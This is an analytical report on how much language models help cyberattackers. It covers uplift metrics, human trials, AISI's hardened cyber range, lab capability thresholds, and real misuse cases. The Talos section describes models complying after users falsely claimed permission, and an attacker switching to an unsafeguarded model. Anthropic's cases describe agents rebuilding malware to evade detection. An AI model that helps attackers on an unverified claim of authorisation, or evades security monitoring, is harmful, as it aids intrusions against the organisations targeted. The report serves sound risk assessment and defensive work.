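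No filter can guarantee safety, but one that stops most attackers and exposes some of the rest is still worth having if it rarely interrupts honest users. The remaining weaknesses are mainly in forms of text that developers didn't anticipate and in harm spread too thinly for any one check to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to look for these weaknesses.

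## What counts as uplift to an attacker

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than the same attacker would using other available means, such as search engines, ready-made hacking tools and other language models. How much it matters that someone gets past a filter depends on how useful the answer is to them. A person who spends 30 hours defeating a classifier gains nothing if the answer is a paragraph from a textbook.

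A measure of uplift has to compare what the same attacker can do with and without the model. If an expert with a model breaks into a network and a beginner without one fails, the difference may be entirely due to the expert's training.

The alternative a model is compared with can change the measured uplift just as much. Suppose a criminal group would break into two companies a year without AI, 24 with a free open-weight model and 30 with a new commercial one. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed crime should look at the 28 extra break-ins. A developer deciding how tightly to restrict the new model should look at the six beyond what the group could manage with the open-weight model, and that number shrinks when someone releases a better open-weight model.

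The alternative should also include the best software the attacker could put around a model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy had 18 models try to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. Comparing the models without a harness would have greatly exaggerated what an attacker gained from access to Mythos.

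### Skill, speed, cost and scale

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose a group makes 100 attempts, of which 2% succeed. With a model it makes 1,000, and 3% succeed:

100 × 0.02 = 2

1,000 × 0.03 = 30

Successes have risen by a factor of 15, from two to 30, because there were 10 times as many attempts (scale) and each was 1.5 times as likely to succeed (skill). Scale alone would have added 18 successes, and skill alone would have added one. The other nine depend on both, because the better success rate also applies to the 900 new attempts.

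Speed and cost matter mainly because they limit the number of attempts. If a group has a budget *B* and *T* hours of labour, and each attempt costs *c* and takes *t* hours, then

attempts = the smaller of *B*/*c* and *T*/*t*

Suppose a group of attackers has $10,000 and 1,000 hours, and each attempt costs $100 and takes 10 hours. Either budget allows 100 attempts. If a model cuts the time per attempt to one hour but not the cost, the group finishes sooner but still runs out of money after 100 attempts. It can make 1,000 attempts only if the cost also falls to $10. Speed alone still helps in a race, for instance to exploit a newly announced flaw before administrators install the update.

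The cost that matters to an attacker is the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. The Decoder reports AISI's figures for one attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If Opus succeeded half the time and DeepSeek once in 200 attempts (both rates are invented), a success would still cost more with DeepSeek, at $238 compared with $170, and the 199 failures might alert the victim.

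The calculation treats all successes as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Attackers tend to choose the most profitable targets first, so the extra 900 attempts would probably go to smaller companies. If that halved the average harm per success, total harm would rise by a factor of 7.5 instead of 15. That is still a large increase, but a test of skill alone would have shown only the factor of 1.5.

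### Information that is already online

A model can give attackers uplift even if it only repeats what anyone can find online, because it can help them make more attempts. Suppose a group succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the model teaches it nothing, so that rate stays the same. The model may still find the relevant information, adapt it to each target and write the code much faster than a person could. If the group can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, it has 20 successes instead of two. The common objection that restricting models is pointless because their information is already public is therefore wrong, since it considers only the attackers' skill and not the number of attempts they can make.

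The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes much the same outside the laboratory. It found that attackers' AI tools provide "no new capability" and exploit no new kinds of weakness, but said they make attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A model can often give an attacker uplift even when every fact involved is public, because having information is different from being able to use it. A beginner may find a published exploit and have no idea why it fails on a particular server. A model that can read the error message and correct the code gives that person help that a search engine doesn't.

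The objection that the information is already public holds for some outputs. A general explanation of how ransomware works saves the reader a minute of searching, and having to spend that minute would not have stopped an attack. The objection also holds for a person who would make a single attempt with a program that already works. Before accepting it, an evaluator should ask what limits the attacker. If the limit is time or money, public availability does not show that the output is harmless.

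### Novices, criminals and state teams

Many novices would have almost no chance of breaking into a company without help, so comparing their chances with and without a model as a ratio is misleading. If a model raises a novice's chance from 0.01% to 1%, the chance has risen a hundredfold, but the attack will still almost certainly fail. The number of novices matters more. If ten thousand novices made one attempt each, about one would succeed without the model and about 100 with it.

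Professional criminals can already break into poorly protected companies. They are limited mostly by labour and money, so a model helps them most by making attempts cheaper and more numerous. It can also let a novice operate much like a small criminal business. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, mentions a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords.

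A state team often wants one particular target, such as a defence ministry, and can't switch to an easier one. It may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so it gains far more from a higher success rate or a supply of undiscovered flaws than from more attempts. Raising its chance of success from 40% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.25, but the resulting harm could exceed that from all the novices' successes combined.

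One number can't describe a model's uplift. An evaluator should name the attacker, the target and the alternative, and give both the ratio and the absolute difference.

### Trials with people

The most direct evidence of uplift comes from comparing how people perform with and without a model. In an early trial for CyberSecEval 3 in 2024, Meta had 62 employees, about half of them security specialists, attempt hacking exercises first without a language model and then with Llama 3 405B. Meta found no statistically significant improvement. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison, and the model is now obsolete.

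Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a smaller but better-controlled test of a newer model, published in November. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, which is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. They matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of this work, and gave the model to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Only the network's outer section was directly accessible, so participants had to go through it to reach the internal part.

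The people with a model used Claude Code running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Yu and colleagues chose this combination partly because its safety refusals seldom interrupted authorised testing. The comparison group could not use a language model. Experts checked each reported weakness against evidence from the test and scored it from one to eight points for severity.

| Result | People with the model | People without it | Model alone, one run |
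|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Findings in the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | None |
| Attempts on forbidden systems | 505 in total | 8 in total | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both the higher score and more findings. If the model made no difference, a result at least this one-sided in either direction would occur by chance about once in 2,500 trials. The size of the effect is less certain. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with the model, but with only 20 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 24 to 76 points. (This treats the groups as independent and ignores the pairing.)

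Most of the gain was in the number of findings, which was 2.7 times as high with the model. The average finding was about 10% less severe, at 4.3 points instead of 4.8. The model also didn't replace the most skilled people, since the highest score in the trial, 158, went to someone working without a model.

In the run without a person, the model scored higher than the average person in either group but never reached the internal network, whereas most people using the same model did. They intervened 1,131 times, about seven times per person per hour, and in almost half of these interventions they told the model what to do next. An evaluator who saw only the automated run could easily have concluded that the model wouldn't help anyone reach the internal network. One unaided run can't establish how often the model would fail, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a failed automated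 test as evidence of no uplift.

The trial measures what a model adds for someone who would otherwise have none, but it is becoming unusual not to have one. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used language models for it in the past year. To measure what a new model adds, a trial would need a third group using the best model already available. A penetration test also differs from a crime because testers receive points for every weakness they document, while a criminal may need only one and has to avoid getting caught.

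### Automated tests and expert judgement

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so most evidence about models comes from automated tests in which a model works alone. These tests are easy to repeat and compare. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This is a clear increase in ability, but there was no human comparison, so the result can't show how much either model would help a person who could already solve some of the challenges.

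An automated test may exaggerate a model's usefulness to attackers if its tasks leave out something real attackers struggle with, or understate it if a person could correct a mistake that stops the model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* criticises evaluators for relying on capture-the-flag contests, in which a participant solves a self-contained puzzle to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Yu and colleagues note that a penetration test, by contrast, requires people to decide which weaknesses are worth pursuing and whether their evidence is good enough.

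Experts can estimate quantities that neither method measures well, such as how often attackers would try and how much damage they would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes models of different attacks, with estimates of how AI would change the risk from each. The estimates came from human experts and from language models playing the part of experts.

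The estimated risk rose in nearly all the scenarios, and rose most for phishing by the least capable attackers. It fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware from a moderately capable group. Giving attackers a tool is unlikely to have caused these falls, because they could ignore one that didn't help. The falls may instead reflect inconsistent estimates of the separate steps. Uplift was also not clearly related to attackers' ability, so it isn't safe to assume that novices always gain the most.

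Trials are the best evidence of how much a model helps the people tested, automated tests show what the model can do alone, and expert estimates extend the results to attackers who would never volunteer for a trial. An estimate is much more convincing when it starts from a measured effect, such as the one Yu and colleagues found, than when it rests entirely on judgement.

### What the companies treat as serious

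A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on dangerous abilities, but they describe serious cyber risk differently. The table uses OpenAI's current definition of Critical and the 2025 wording for the rest. These companies revise their policies often, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to their reasoning than to their current rules.

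| Company and level | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
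| Anthropic, cyber operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks; an ability to investigate, without a formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | In February 2025, reduce the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more; from September 2025, add enough uplift to increase expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's High level is mostly about scale, while its Critical level is about skill against difficult targets. OpenAI's 2025 policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind first used cost and later expected harm, which combines all the factors in the earlier calculation. Anthropic's description covered both better and more automated attacks, such as complex malware and widespread intrusions that are hard to detect.

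Only Google DeepMind's wording directly concerns uplift. Its original test, a tenfold reduction in cost, was fairly easy to express as a measurement, although it would miss a model that let a state team do something it couldn't otherwise do at any price. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure it before a release.

OpenAI defines Critical without reference to an attacker's alternatives. A model could therefore be Critical and add nothing to what attackers can already do, if an equally capable one were free to download. A cheap model that made thousands of simple attacks possible might greatly increase harm without being Critical. But OpenAI can test a model against this definition before release without predicting what criminals will do.

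### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

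The drop from 100% to 39.0% suggests the original result was a poor measure of how Astra would handle unfamiliar software, although the new flaws may also have been harder. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This is stronger evidence for the rating than any score on known flaws, because the training data can't have contained a published solution.

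OpenAI also reports expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results go well beyond writing malware on request, but the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led assessments OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may reasonably have concluded that a model able to do this could also break into many similar systems. That is an extrapolation, and the published examples don't establish how many systems the model could break into or how much the experts contributed. It is sensible to act on safeguards before this is certain.

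The rating describes what the model can do with suitable tools and access, not what a member of the public can get from it. The published results came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, and OpenAI put tighter limits on the general release. OpenAI also wants safeguards against harmful actions the model takes without being asked. Uplift doesn't cover those actions, because there is no attacker to help.

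### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives the results for the hardest of these, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

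Zero Energy represents a company that does confidential commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, with no further guidance.

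EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

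Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to rule out luck. If the true success rate were 78%, a model would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. But repeating the test on one network gives little information about the success rate on a network with a different design.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack:

- AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so a user of the public service would not have had the same help.
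- Automated security software was running on the computers, but no people or AI systems were responding to alerts.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.

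Of these, the router mistake makes the result hardest to interpret, because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to include. The models still had to get through the internal defences, but the test can't show whether they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The goal was also narrow, because the models had to gain administrative control, which is a major part of many attacks, but didn't have to steal a large amount of data or remain hidden for months.

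Zero Energy differed from real companies in other ways that could make them either harder or easier to attack. It was small, ran entirely on its own computers and had no real users or forgotten old systems. Many organisations use cloud services with different protections. But real employees click on phishing links, and old systems often have well-known flaws, so a typical company may be easier to enter. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

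The second half of OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns planning and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. AISI's test is closer to this than the browser and operating-system assessments are, so it strengthens the case for the September rating. However, AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker.

### From a test to the world

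The Zero Energy test establishes only that the two models can reliably break into this network without human help. To claim uplift, one also has to show that the test resembles real attacks, that attackers can obtain the ability tested, that they couldn't achieve as much without it, and that lacking it was holding them back.

The lack of human defenders is the main reason to doubt the resemblance. AISI gave a similar warning about its earlier ranges, where a model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour of a 15.4-hour run. The chance of finishing is then

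0.9¹⁵·⁴ ≈ 20%

The 10% is invented, and a real team's chances would vary from hour to hour. Even so, at $168 a run, five runs for each success would cost about $840. Defenders who stop four runs in five prevent most break-ins, but they won't necessarily make the attack too expensive. To do that, they could make repeated attempts harder or share what they learn so that later runs fail too.

Access is currently the main limit on uplift to attackers. AISI tested the models without safeguards, but most attackers would have to use a public version that refuses many requests, through an account the provider monitors. They could try a jailbreak, obtain somebody else's approved account or wait for a similar open-weight model. AISI found that open models lagged by about seven months on The Last Ones, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.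 Access may become easier, but the Zero Energy result doesn't show that ordinary criminals have it now.

There is also no comparison with what the attacker would have done without the model. A skilled state team might already be able to break into Zero Energy, in which case the model would mainly save it time and money. A novice almost certainly couldn't, so the gain in skill could be very large. Yu and colleagues make this comparison for a different model and network. Their trial makes it very plausible that people would benefit from a more capable model too, but nobody can calculate Astra's uplift from that trial.

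It is also unclear whether most attackers are held back by an inability to attack hardened networks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find on a vast scale. A ransomware group with plenty of poorly protected targets has little reason to spend 15 hours on a well-protected one, and would benefit more from attempts that take less effort. The ability to defeat strong defences matters most to attackers who are after a particular organisation, and to organisations that had relied on being harder to attack than others.

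Attackers may also become more capable without causing visibly more harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Reports are an imperfect measure, since people may be less likely to suspect a more convincing message. But if writing the message had been the main obstacle to phishing, a widely available writing tool would probably have had a clearer effect.

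A high test score therefore doesn't prove real-world uplift, although it makes uplift more likely, especially for people who would otherwise lack the skill. It is much more useful for deciding when to add safeguards than for estimating how many attacks will follow. Developers can measure a model's ability before release, but they may be unable to prove uplift until attacks have harmed people, and by then the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it.

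AISI could run a better experiment without waiting for real attacks. After correcting the router and adding a team of defenders, it could invite novices and experienced testers to attack Zero Energy. Within each group, it could randomly assign some people to Astra, some to the best open-weight model and the rest to ordinary tools. The difference between Astra and ordinary tools would show how much AI adds, and the difference between Astra and the open-weight model would show how much of that restricting Astra could prevent. AISI could also record the time, cost and number of attempts to separate a gain in skill from a gain in scale.

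## What attackers have gained so far

Researchers can learn some things from real attacks that they can't learn from laboratory tests, because real attackers choose their own targets and face defenders who want to stop them. But real attacks are harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign criminals to work with or without a model, and investigators learn only about attacks that somebody noticed. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security software or AI models, and each sees a different part of what attackers do.

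### Three uses of a model

Attackers have used language models to write malware in advance, to supply code to malware that is already running, and to carry out steps of an attack as agents.

The ransomware family FunkSec is an example of the first use. Several groups of researchers believe its developer generated part of the code with a language model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found FunkSec on customers' computers in the first half of 2025. The ransomware tried to switch off Windows' antivirus software, delete backup copies and replace the desktop picture with a ransom note. Palo Alto's products blocked every version, so the attackers gained nothing from these customers.

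Malware that calls a model while running is rarer. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported its first two examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, in November 2025. Such programs use a model to write new scripts or disguise their own code. A Russian state-backed group used PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine to collect system information and documents, while PROMPTFLUX appeared to be still in development. Google called the technique "nascent". It mainly helps attackers avoid detection, but the malware stops working properly if it loses its connection to the model. Attackers can avoid this weakness by having a model write several versions in advance.

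According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a system of agents that found and collected thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

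It isn't clear how much of the break-in the agents did. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes agents compromising the cloud system as well, whereas in SiliconANGLE's account the attacker got in before assembling the agents. The clearest gain is speed, because building and running the operation took six hours in total. But criminals automated password theft long before language models existed, and nobody has published how long an experienced criminal with ready-made scripts would have needed for the same job.

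### What a security company sees on its customers' computers

Unit 42 included FunkSec in a larger analysis published in August 2026. The researchers gathered 405 malware samples with some link to AI from Palo Alto's own file-analysis service, from VirusTotal and from published research. They searched records from customers' computers for the same files and found only 12, or 3%.

The files that never reached a customer were mostly demonstrations, tests by security teams, and ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody can withdraw money from, so whoever wrote it can't have expected to profit. This is good evidence that counts of "AI malware" in public collections greatly overstate how much of it criminals use.

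Even the 12 are a mixed group. Unit 42 mentions seven versions of FunkSec in its text but lists eight files, the number needed to reach 12. One of the other four was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, more than any other sample. Unit 42 treats it as an example of criminals exploiting AI's popularity, which they can do without a model's help. Unit 42 included another file because it arrived in campaigns that used AI-branded bait.

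A security company's records can show that a particular file reached a real customer, how many organisations encountered it and whether the product stopped it. They are much weaker evidence about attacks Unit 42 didn't look for, because it searched only for the hashes of files it already had. If an attacker had a model write a different program for each of a thousand companies, and nobody uploaded any of the programs to a public collection, the search would have missed them all. An agent that signs in with a stolen password and uses the victim's own administrative tools may leave no malicious file to find.

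The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, although the analysis came out 14 months later. They end before the six-hour theft and the other agent attacks that Google and Anthropic have described. Palo Alto's customers are also better protected than the small charities and volunteer projects that can't afford such products, and attackers may do better against these groups.

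The most important missing comparison is with ordinary malware. Public collections contain many files that never spread, whoever wrote them. If Unit 42 had taken 405 ordinary samples from the same sources and found 3% of them on customers' computers, AI would have made no difference to how often malware reached a target. If it had found 30%, the AI-linked samples would look much less successful.

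Without that comparison, SecurityWeek's headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* claims more than the data can support. The evidence for faster development is also thin. Unit 42 points to seven FunkSec builds in six days, but a build is just a compiled version of a program, and a programmer can make seven in an afternoon. The time needed to write the first version would be more informative.

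In an earlier article, Unit 42 saw gains in attackers' efficiency but no meaningful change in their capabilities. That may well have been true of the attacks it could observe, but by the time of the August analysis, Google was reporting cases of a different kind.

### Google's reports from November 2025 to November 2026

Google has a wider view than a search for known files would give, because it draws on investigations by its incident-response business Mandiant, records of misuse of its Gemini models and its own tracking of hackers. None of these sources is a random sample. Mandiant mostly sees breaches serious enough for the victim to call in investigators, and Gemini records don't cover what people do with other companies' models.

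In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) explains that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check in addition to the password, in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. A criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a fix followed.

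Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, but the criminals had also made errors that probably interfered with the exploit's use. If so, they had an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knew about but couldn't use it properly. They seem to have gained skill from the model, but only at one stage of the attack. Measuring that gain would require knowing whether the group could have found the flaw without a model.

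Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) contains the strongest claim. On an exposed server, investigators found a system that attackers used to prepare their operations, and named it exploit_agent. It connected several AI agents to leading commercial models and to models running on the attackers' own machines. When a software maker released a security update, the system compared the old and new code to find the flaw the update fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it automatically. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets.

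News reports differ on how much of the attack was automatic. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) claims only that the system went from update to exploit without a person. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because somebody had to set the system up, and its configuration file has a comment in Russian showing where to enter the access keys. The server held victims' data, mostly connected with French media, entertainment and education websites, which shows that the attackers got into some systems. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so exploit_agent may not have made every break-in.

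Removing people from the process can increase both speed and scale, since the system can watch for updates all night and attack many websites. It doesn't guarantee working exploits. Otto reports that after an update on 21 October fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. If 300 appeared and only 2% worked, attackers would still have had six, while defenders would have had to sort through all 300. (Both numbers are invented.)

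Autonomous attacks also leave a lot of evidence. Riley reports that this currently makes the systems easier to detect, so attackers seem to be giving up some stealth for speed.

A case involving PaperCut, a maker of printer management software, shows why the speed may be worth it. Attackers exploited two flaws in its servers in late August, before the flaws became public. Within a day of the announcement, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the announcement, a campaign that investigators believe also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the whole Windows network within minutes. An administrator who installs updates once a month would have been too late. The researchers' exploits show that a model could do the work quickly, but not how long the attackers would have taken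 without one.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Few other figures cover a period before the recent agent attacks. The increase is consistent with AI making such flaws easier to find, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. August is only one month, attackers often use two flaws together, as in the PaperCut case, and defenders with better AI tools may be noticing more attacks.

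John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. The first claim is plausible, but if it is true, investigators have no attackers without AI to use as a comparison and will have to estimate the benefit from earlier years' records.

### Prompts left on attackers' computers

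Most investigators have to infer what the model contributed to an attack. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, could often see this directly in logs they collected from attackers' own computers. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record what users ask, and some attackers had left these records behind.

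The requests fell into three groups. Some people used a model to write malicious software. Others used it to run larger criminal campaigns. Many were looking for software flaws, often for bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws to them. The last group is hard to classify because honest researchers make the same requests.

Models refused much less effectively than one might expect from their scores on refusal tests. Most users who met resistance said they had permission, and the model complied. Biasini found no sophisticated encoding in the logs, so these attackers apparently had little need to disguise their requests in the ways researchers have spent years testing. One user whose model refused switched to a version without safeguards, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website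 with traffic, but only after the attacker's tools were finished.

These failures don't show how often models refuse malicious requests, because people who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to study, and careful attackers could have deleted their logs or used a chatbot in a web browser. Refusal tests also tend to end after one answer, while these users could reply, lie or change models. A model might therefore refuse nearly every malicious request in a test and still help most of the persistent attackers whose logs investigators recover.

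Biasini concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines how much they get from AI. Novices made working malware, but it had few functions and they couldn't improve it. Experienced users got sophisticated results because they knew what to ask for and when to push the model further.

This convincingly describes what people built, but it doesn't measure uplift. Experienced programmers would have built better software than novices even without a model. Suppose a model raises the usefulness of a novice's work from 0 to 3 and an expert's from 7 to 9. The expert's program is much better, but the novice gained more. To find out who benefits most, researchers would need examples of what the same people could do before they had a model.

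The logs show that some novices made programs they probably couldn't have written alone. Criminals who were already running campaigns mainly gained scale.

### What Anthropic saw on its own service

An AI company can see the requests attackers send to its service, and sometimes the commands an agent runs on a victim's network. In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller with only basic coding skills who had used Claude to write ransomware. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used agents to carry out most of an attack.

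Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. In terms of skill, speed, cost and scale, the main gains in four of the cases were roughly these:

| Operation | Who ran it | Reported reach | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage focused on Ukraine | Russian-speaking operators, probably linked to the state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Speed and scale |
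| Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from roughly 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | Speed, scale and cost |
| Search for unknown flaws | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Scale, perhaps skill |
| Theft and publication of political data | One French-speaking activist | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | Scale and cost, perhaps skill |

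In the espionage case, agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic and Unit 42 were looking at different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Unit 42's conclusion that AI changes how people write malware but doesn't help it avoid detection. Rebuilding a file can defeat signatures, but a product that monitors behaviour may still notice the new version. Anthropic also qualifies its claim that attackers can now outpace new detections with "at least in theory".

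The extortion cases show how quickly agents can work once they are inside a system. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers copied the sign-in tokens of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. The tokens were all stored at one supplier, so the average of about 50 minutes per company is misleading. Breaking into a supplier exposes many of its customers with or without AI, so the number of victims is a poor measure of what the agents added.

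Stolen access keys reduced the attackers' costs. The activist ran the whole campaign for a month on other people's keys, and the owners paid for the computing. The requests also appeared to come from the owners, which makes account monitoring less effective. Some of the extortion group also used keys they found on victims' systems.

Anthropic's evidence is more direct than a security company's, but it has gaps. The company selected the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. It can't see what the attackers did with other models, and some of its information about the damage comes from the attackers' claims. It also doesn't know what they would have achieved without Claude, or with an open-weight model. For example, the activist might have got into 12 of the 42 targets without AI, or into none.

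None of the cyberattacks involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' safeguards, which is plausible, but attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse them than the older models, because Fable 5 came out only in June and few organisations had access to Mythos.

### Familiar attacks, done faster

The simplest interpretation is that AI mainly speeds up attacks people already knew how to carry out. Anthropic's September cases fit this well. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing, SQL injection and unpatched computers, and Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same view.

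A familiar type of attack can still be hard to defend against if it uses a flaw that defenders don't know about. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group's agents reported more than a dozen possible zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in one month. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory that several flaws in a major security product were real. Installing every available update wouldn't have protected victims from attacks that used such flaws.

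Working faster can make an attack succeed even when the technique stays the same. If attackers need three weeks to exploit a newly repaired flaw, an organisation that installs updates every fortnight is safe from that attack. If they need four days, as in the PaperCut campaign, the organisation is exposed for up to ten days.

This interpretation is right about most of the known techniques, but it doesn't follow that the harm will stay about the same.

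### What small groups can do

Others see a larger change. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's findings mean that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic writes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks.

The activist, the six-hour theft and the extortion cases suggest that agents are replacing a lot of the labour in an attack. The activist is the best example. In about a month, one person attacked 42 organisations, took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data and built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. This would normally take several people to write the tools, study each target and sort the stolen data, but agents can do these jobs in parallel.

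The evidence that language models replace expertise is weaker, because small groups can be skilled. One of the Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The activist knew enough to direct several agents and develop an exploit with Claude's help. In the Talos logs, people without such knowledge got much poorer results. Capable individuals also broke into large organisations before language models existed, so one person's success can't show that AI made it possible.

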